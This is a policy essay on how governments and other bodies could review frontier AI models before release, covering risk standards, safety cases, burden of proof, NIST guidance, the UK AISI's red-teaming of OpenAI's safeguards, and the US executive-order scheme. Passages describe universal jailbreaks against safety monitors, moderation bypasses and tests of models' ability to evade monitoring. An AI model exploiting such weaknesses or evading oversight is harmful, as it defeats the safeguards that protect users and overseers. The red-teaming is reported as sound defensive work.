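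A benefit-risk test counts what people would lose if the model were not released. If security teams use the model to find flaws and prevent three attacks a year, the benefit is the $15 million in the table, and the model passes as it stands with a net benefit of $9 million. The extra monitoring would raise the net benefit to $11 million, so a reviewer who wanted the best version of the release, and not just an acceptable one, would still require it. The net figure doesn't show who gains and who loses. A hospital that criminals attack is no better off because the developer's other customers benefit. The estimate of benefits will also usually come from the developer.

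A safety case is a way to show that a model meets a standard, so one of the other standards is needed to define "acceptably safe". British regulators have long required safety cases from operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. For the imagined model, the developer might claim that public release stays within the 0.2% absolute limit. That claim would depend on three others: that the model raises attackers' success rate by no more than six points, that the safeguards keep out nine in ten groups, and that monitoring catches half of the rest before they do damage. If a reviewer is 80% confident in each of the three, and they are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all three is only 51%, which is a poor basis for public release. If the model were released only to twenty security companies whose staff the developer had checked, the argument would barely depend on the safeguards,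 and the reviewer could accept it.

A first scheme should probably pair a capability limit with safeguards and require developers to prove compliance through a safety case. Reviewers can measure more of this standard than of an absolute risk limit, and it does not loosen whenever a rival behaves badly. Someone should still at least roughly estimate the absolute risk that its thresholds imply, because otherwise nobody will know whether 95% is strict or lax.

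### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit that would apply during development as well as at release. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

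Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its initial training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematics problems at around 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2.1 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

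On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called on companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay named no outside body to verify compliance.

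Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute because it falls when a developer improves a model by training more efficiently, while the compute figure can stay the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric for limits of this kind.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He gave three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit. It doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A developer can change the loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

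Figures in the oaoage summary support the first reason strongly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that banned any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz noticed the same problem between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's pretraining score hardly improved in that time, so nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes the measure more useful now than it would have been in 2024.

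Companies also can't yet compare their scores, because each one measures loss on its own private code and their models divide text into tokens differently. An outside reviewer could fix part of this by keeping a secret collection of text and measuring the loss per character. This wouldn't fully correct for differences in training data, since a model trained on more of a certain kind of text will predict it better. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

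Kaplan would use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also raised the idea of putting outside evaluators inside the companies. His approach seems better than a perplexity limit alone. For the imagined model, a reviewer could not use perplexity to judge whether criminals could get past the safeguards, and would still need one of the six standards above. Perplexity could be useful earlier, as a warning that a model in training is likely to be much stronger than the last one and that the reviewer should prepare.

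### Who has to prove what

All of these rules depend on estimates that may be very uncertain. In the example, one attack in 1,000 was a catastrophe. Suppose the evidence supports anything from one in 300 to one in 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe with the model's help is then between 0.04% and 1.3% a year, and the 0.2% limit falls within that range. Whether the model can be released therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that the risk is below the limit, it can't release the model. If the government has to prove that the risk is above the limit, it can't stop the release.

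A high threshold for harm is much more demanding when the government has to prove that a model meets it, especially if the developer holds most of the evidence. This was part of the argument over Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

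The main reason to put the burden of proof on the developer before release is that it has the model, the test records and the staff who built it, and can run a missing experiment more cheaply than anyone else. If the government had the burden, a developer would do better in a dispute by testing less. The developer also earns the money from a release, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people, and the mistake cannot be reversed if the weights are open.

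The objection is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. A cautious reviewer could always ask for one more test while hospitals and banks go without a tool that might protect them. So the developer's burden of proof should have limits. The reviewer should publish in advance which dangers the developer must address and what evidence would be enough, and should have to explain any refusal in those terms. For a model below the trigger, the government should have to show why a release is dangerous. If the evidence for a model above the trigger is thin, the reviewer could still allow a release to a small group of partners on the developer's own servers. The developer could then use what it learns to make the case for a wider release.

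## What can guidance do without a power to refuse release?

A burden of proof has consequences only if someone can refuse a release. In Britain and the United States, developers mostly get advice instead, either general guidance for all developers or advice about one model.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST's main pre-release guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). It covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to build a weapon or attack computer systems, but not accidents. It sets seven objectives and suggests voluntary ways to meet them.

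| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Identify misuse risk | Before training, forecast the model's abilities from similar models already in use, and list who might misuse it and how |
| Plan | Match safeguards to the expected abilities, and decide what to do if the safeguards prove too weak |
| Protect the model | Guard the weights against thieves and insiders, and adjust or halt development if the risk of theft is too high |
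| Measure | Test the model's abilities during and after training, and have a red team attack its safeguards |
| Mitigate before release | Estimate the risk that remains, and consider changing or delaying the release |
| Monitor | Look for misuse after release, pay people who find flaws, and promise not to sue good-faith researchers |
| Disclose | Publish test methods and results, and report misuse |

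Some of the advice on testing is specific. As in UK AISI's tiers, a developer can start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive, precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. A red team often has less time and money than a real attacker, so the developer should compensate by giving it extra access or splitting a hard task into easier parts.

The draft also suggests a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release. Suppose a red team needs 200 hours to get past a model's safeguards, and the developer expects real attackers to give up after 150. If someone then publishes a trick that saves 60 hours, the safeguards are no longer strong enough. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is worse or the estimate less certain.

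The draft is weakest on the release decision, because it leaves each developer to decide how much risk is too much. Two companies could follow every practice with the same model, and one could release it while the other held it back. The draft also uses an added-risk standard, which loosens each time a competitor releases a model.

NIST published this second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The comment period ended in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version.

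### Guidance on testing methods

NIST has since worked more on guidance about how to test. In January 2026 CAISI released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

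Reporting uncertainty matters because a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, applied a more elaborate statistical method to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST found that the method often measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

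In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers responded to the benchmark draft with their findings on how reliably AI agents perform. An average score can make a model look safer than it is on dangerous tasks, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

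NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, came out on November 24, 2026. It is about measuring uplift and is open for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

Other governments' testers have started to use this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for problems specific to testing agents. But it does not cover how to interpret results, so a developer could follow it carefully and still not know which score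 should delay a release.

### Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations. It published its *Model Deployment Guidance* for comment in October 2023. A developer uses a website to choose a type of model and a type of release, and gets a list of recommended practices for that combination. If a model falls between two types, the guidance tells the developer to choose the more capable one.

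The types of model range from specialised tools for narrow tasks to frontier models, and the types of release include open access and restricted access, where users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. For a frontier model with open access, the 2023 advice was to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". The blogger Tim Boucher, who tried that combination, summarised the advice as "don't do that". So guidance can come close to a refusal, although the developer can still publish the weights.

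Guidance like this becomes outdated quickly. The November 2024 version of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) lists the ability to take direct actions in the real world as one sign of a frontier model. Many ordinary commercial products can now do this. The organisation has also tried to deal with individual models that change after release. Its advice for less capable open models (Partnership on AI, 2024) calls for renewed governance when a significant update adds capabilities.

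### Individual advice and the fixes that followed

The best-documented case of advice before a release is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and three months before it released GPT-5. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again.

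UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, against the systems that monitor users. OpenAI used these attacks to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. The institute also found configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the settings. In response to other reports, OpenAI trained its classifiers further or fixed how it enforced its policies.

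OpenAI says UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. This is fairly good evidence that advice can improve a product even when the adviser can't refuse release, but it comes mostly from the developer. OpenAI doesn't give the attacks' success rates before and after the fixes, or say which fixes it finished before each launch.

OpenAI also took advice from people outside government. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch.

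CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent only after its release, so the case is a good example of advice leading to a quick repair, but not to one before release.

OpenAI could fix all of these flaws without giving up the launch, and it had its own reasons to fix them. Advice would probably work less well if a reviewer concluded that a model was too capable to release, because the only remedy would be to delay the model or restrict who could use it. Drug companies also get advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they apply for approval, but they know the same agency will later decide whether they can sell the drug.

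### How guidance gains force

A law can give guidance force by referring to it. President Biden's order did this by tying developers' reports to NIST's future red-teaming guidelines, but the order was revoked before AI 800-1 got past its second draft. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by giving a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. However, that profile is a separate document from AI 800-1, and the Texas law doesn't specifically regulate the release of frontier models. In the EU, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

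Purchasers can also make guidance binding. The US Defense Department's contracts require many suppliers to follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive government information. A company can refuse, but then it loses the contract. NIST hopes that AI 800-2 will inform purchases of AI, but whether major customers will refuse to buy a frontier model whose developer ignored NIST's advice is still conjecture. Insurers also have an obvious reason to ask what a developer tested before release, but the expectation that they will is so far based on their incentives rather than on what they have done.

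A court might treat guidance as evidence of reasonable care, since American courts have often let juries consider published safety codes in negligence cases. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lost cargo because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs didn't carry them either. A developer that followed weak industry guidance could also be held liable.

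For AI, this route is still conjecture. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that a different NIST draft could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. AI 800-1 would also be awkward to use as evidence, because a developer could point out that NIST never finished it.

Finally, a developer may follow guidance because it fears stricter regulation. This explanation is plausible, but it is also conjecture and very hard to test, since companies rarely admit to such a motive. Britain considered compulsory testing in 2026, yet Anthropic still withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI that September. That seems to count against the explanation, but the Trump administration had its own objections to sharing models with Britain, so it is unclear what the case shows.

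### Objections and replies

Developers can ignore guidance, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Published guidance at least gives customers and journalists a standard to compare a company's conduct with, but only if the company discloses what it did. A developer that ignores the advice on testing may ignore the advice on disclosure too, so guidance must be backed by at least a disclosure law to have much effect on an unwilling company.

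Another objection is that companies help write the guidance they are supposed to follow. Partnership on AI said experts from Meta and Microsoft, among others, helped develop its 2023 guidance. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft of AI 800-1. That doesn't prove the changes were bad. Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and NIST received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. But outsiders need to see which changes each commenter requested. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, which was a mistake if it wants people to trust the guidance.

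Guidance can also turn into a rule without the public procedure a rule needs. The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires by editing a document that was supposed to be voluntary. Secrecy makes this worse; the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. NIST's practice of publishing drafts for comment is much better. Lawmakers could also name a particular edition and vote again to adopt a new one.

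However, guidance can change much faster than a statute. In October 2026, about three months after Anthropic discovered the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. But guidance can also stall, as AI 800-1 did after going from its first draft to its second in six months.

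Guidance also lets people try out an idea before it becomes law. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offered the organization's own guidance, published a year earlier, to EU officials as a model for their rules. But a trial is useful only if somebody checks the results. NIST has at least published a proposal for evaluating its work on AI standards, Lane's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026). One useful check for pre-release guidance would be to have the same red team test models from developers that followed the advice and from developers that didn't, and compare how many serious flaws it finds in each group.

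## Which bodies could review models or issue guidance?

Issuing guidance takes some expertise and a way to consult people, and NIST and Partnership on AI have both done it. Reviewing a model takes much more. The reviewer needs engineers who can get a model to perform as well as it can at hacking or biology, and secure computers, because an unreleased model could be stolen. For some tests it also needs classified knowledge, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks. It needs legal authority in case a developer refuses to cooperate, and funding stable enough that nobody can end an unwelcome test by cutting the budget. It should also be independent of both developers and politicians, or people will have little reason to believe its results.

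No existing body has all of these.

| Candidate | Money and staff | Classified knowledge | Legal power over developers | Who could put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Some, through other agencies | None | The White House |
| NSA | Secret | The most, but mainly about hacking | Decides which models the voluntary scheme covers | The president and the Defense Department |
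| New US board | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | The president, through appointments |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | Some, through British security agencies | None | British ministers, and Washington through American developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 | Little of its own | Can demand access to a model | The rest of the European Commission |
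| Private auditors | Varies | Little, without security clearances | Only what a contract or law gives them | The developers that pay them |
| Federally funded research centres | Varies; about 700 staff and $130 million a year at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute | Much, at the defence centres | None | The department that sponsors them |
| International body | Does not exist yet | Whatever governments share | Whatever a treaty gives it | Its member governments |

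### CAISI's money and independence

CAISI has tested unreleased models since 2024, but it is very small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also counted a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brought CAISI's funds for the 2026 financial year to about $15 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

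The think tank estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. Monitoring the field and running tests would take $13.7 million of that, more than CAISI's annual appropriation. The estimate assumes a full cost of about $350,000 per technical employee, so $10 million would cover 28 employees, without any computers. The $84 million total may be too low, since it seems to include only about $6 million for computing.

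Hiring is difficult even with more money. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because it wasn't yet possible to know what the centre would need, FedScoop reports.

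CAISI's legal position is also weak. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not make testing transparent to the public or cover every frontier developer. The centre's mandate can also change quickly, as it did in June 2025 when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted it towards national security and foreign AI. The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish an AI centre by statute, making it harder for a later secretary to close or redirect it.

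CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

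In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

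Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the news agency that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has softened a finding if CAISI publishes nothing, and an informal reporting line may leave no record of who asked for what. Requiring CAISI to publish an unclassified summary of every review by a fixed date, and to list any changes other officials requested, would probably protect its independence more than moving three people back to the Commerce Department.

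### Who tests first, Washington or London?

On September 24, 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the request applied "because they're American companies".

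Anthropic appeared to comply, since it had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners.

The administration later changed its mind, according to the Telegraph, which reported on October 11 that developers could once again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The evidence for the reversal is this one newspaper's report, because representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times.

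The Telegraph reported that the administration had asked developers not to share models with UK AISI at all before release, while Politico reported that Britain could still test a model before release, but only after the Americans had finished. Even then, if UK AISI got a model along with other partners on day 30 and the public got it on day 60, four weeks of light and standard tests would end two days before release, which is too late for most fixes.

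Joint testing, which the American and British institutes did in 2024, would give the British more time than letting the Americans go first, and would protect American networks nearly as well. It would also let each institute catch the other's mistakes. There is still a reasonable case for letting the Americans go first, because a model that finds security flaws is dangerous to American networks as soon as it leaks, and each additional tester adds some risk of a leak.

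UK AISI is legally independent of the White House, but it depends on access that American companies can withdraw whenever their government asks. A larger budget wouldn't solve this. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale there would help with most products, but not with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering in Britain.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

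The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Unlike CAISI, it has large secure computing facilities and knows a great deal about how states attack computer systems. It is therefore a natural choice to test whether a model is good at hacking, but a less obvious one to test for risks from biological weapons or from models that evade human control.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly develop the classified tests. The NSA's director then determines which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. The other two agencies may provide little check on the NSA. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

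In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists objects to giving one agency, the NSA, both a role in setting the standard and the final decision on who meets it. The NSA could label a harmless model dangerous, which would delay the developer and waste the government's time. It could also miss a dangerous one, with no outsider to catch the mistake. Developers can't see the classified tests or check that the NSA treats their rivals the same way, so they have less reason to take part in a voluntary scheme.

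The Federation wants federally funded research centres to do the testing. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are non-profit or university-run organisations that work for the US government under long-term agreements. A developer would give its model to a centre, which would run the classified tests on secure computers and keep complete logs. The centre would report whether the model exceeded or fell below each threshold, or that the result was inconclusive. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The Federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

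Such centres would have no financial stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and AI developers don't fund them. They can also recruit more freely than a government agency. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all of the Federation's candidates, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking. The NSA would also still help write the tests. The proposal would be stronger if the director had to explain in writing to the congressional intelligence committees any decision that went against a centre's findings.

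It is also unclear how quickly the centres could start. The Federation lists Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute among the centres with relevant experience. The institute has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. But in its proposal for a national AI laboratory, the Federation says the institute's AI work is about defence and doesn't amount to comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. The institute's experience may be enough for a test of hacking ability, which is all the executive order requires. A broader review would probably need a new centre, and recent ones have taken 12 to 18 months to set up.

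Secrecy is another problem with putting the NSA in charge. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* asks who will learn the evaluations' conclusions, and argues that the lack of openness undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may want to use the abilities it is supposed to guard against. Some of its tests have to stay secret because a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding how many models the NSA has tested, how long the testing took, or how many models crossed the threshold.

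Having separate bodies write testing guidance and test models has a drawback, because testing methods are still immature and the people who run tests are often the first to see that a standard makes no sense. CAISI does both, which is probably sensible while there are so few experts. Separation matters more once test results have legal or commercial consequences, because an agency that has publicly set a threshold may be reluctant to admit that it set it badly.

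### Who pays the auditor?

Private auditors have a large advantage in hiring experts because they can match salaries that a government agency can't. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls talent the scarcest resource after access, and says expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into the private sector.

Audit firms have a conflict of interest because the developer usually chooses and pays them. OpenAI has proposed that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, longform.social reports, and the auditors in the White House's voluntary accord would also work for the companies they examine. An auditor that gives a client bad news may lose that client. This pressure is stronger in AI than in ordinary accounting because AI auditors have so few clients. If an auditor works for five frontier developers that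 each pay the same, losing one costs it a fifth of its income. The developer also controls how much of the model the auditor sees, so even an auditor that works for free has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

A licensing body could check an auditor's skills and security, ban it from selling consulting services to developers it audits, and stop its staff from auditing a company they have just left. The risk of losing its licence would also give an auditor more reason to be honest. But developers would still pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which was paying it about as much for other services as for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

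There is good evidence that changing how auditors are paid makes their reports more truthful. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

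A similar scheme for AI could charge each developer a fee, let a public body pick the auditor, and have government testers repeat a sample of the tests. Assigning auditors at random would make little difference if only three firms were qualified, and strict licensing requirements could reduce that number further. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that a market of private assessors would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for tests of a particular model's dangerous abilities. Private auditors are better suited to slower work, such as checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

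### A new board, the EU AI Office or an international body

Congress could create a new reviewer with its own budget and legal powers, and Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI Safety Board. Congress usually protects such boards from political interference by giving members fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for misconduct. That protection is now doubtful, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Trade Commission while courts heard their challenges. Requiring a new board to publish its results and giving it funding that doesn't need yearly renewal might protect it better.

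A reviewer with legal power also needs enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory but let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. An underfunded CAISI would miss many deadlines, and a government that disliked the rule could defeat it by withholding funds. A new board would compete with CAISI for the same few experts, so Congress would probably do better to give CAISI a legal basis and a larger budget than to create another body.

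The EU AI Office already has legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but that figure included lawyers, economists and administrators. The Commission has no intelligence service, so it depends on member states to choose to share classified knowledge. It also promotes AI investment in Europe and negotiates trade with the United States, and either role could make it reluctant to act against an American developer.

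An international body would be the hardest to create. Leading scientists called in 2026 for one to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Any one government would find such a body harder to control, and its review could replace several national ones. But the US government hesitated in September to let even Britain, one of its closest intelligence partners, test American models early, so it is very unlikely to give an unreleased model to a body that includes China.

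Such a body could more realistically start by agreeing on testing methods, as the network of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU already does, and by testing open-weight models after their release. Anyone can download those models, so the body wouldn't need a government's permission or a developer's help to test them.

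## How has the voluntary review scheme in the United States worked?

The American scheme has two parts. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers, and Executive Order 14409 adds a check on models that are unusually good at hacking.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is a lot for such a small centre, and it suggests that the large developers were cooperating routinely. But NIST didn't say how many evaluations found a serious problem or led a developer to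 change its plans. It described the purpose as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements, and it mentioned no power to delay a release.

### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Its third section, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a check with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
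2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses that threshold. The NSA's director decides.
3. If the model crosses it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order counts the window back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government a window of only a weekend would still be within the terms. Section 3 contains no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests.

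The order also rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' other legal powers and denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. Both provisions are standard in executive orders, but they mattered here because ten days later the government compelled a developer under a different law, which did not contradict the order.

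An abandoned draft from May would have given the government 90 days for its review. The administration dropped it over concerns about competition with China, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), which cites the Council on Foreign Relations. Tech Jacks Solutions describes the 90-day review as mandatory and says AI companies reportedly wanted 14 days, which the White House has not confirmed. These are weak sources for the details, but better-placed reporters also found that officials had argued for weeks over how compulsory the scheme should be.

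The Congressional Research Service said the final version could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that federal systems holding many developers' secrets would attract hackers. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order voluntary in form but noted how much machinery it created, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window.

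### The unpublished framework

The order required a framework explaining how developers would take part. On August 3, a White House official said that the administration had finished it on time but did not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that on August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

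What outsiders know about the contents comes mostly from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. They described the following terms to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It contains no clear definition of either phrase.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
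- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Companies should submit versions that are as close as possible to what they will release.

If these accounts are right, the framework differs from the order, whose threshold depends only on hacking ability. The framework's phrase "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. A developer whose model is excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking can't tell from these terms whether the government expects to see it.

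The limit on employees is also ambiguous. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) thinks it may apply to the developer's own staff. In that case, a developer would have to cut back internal use of its best model for up to a month, a far greater burden than lending the government a copy. The limit would then also address the risks of internal use, which most release rules ignore. If the limit applies only to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

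Leaving out open models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can't take back weights after publishing them. But the exclusion spares smaller companies a burden, and a voluntary American scheme was never likely to reach Chinese developers. Nolan found that some open-model companies were still unhappy because they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

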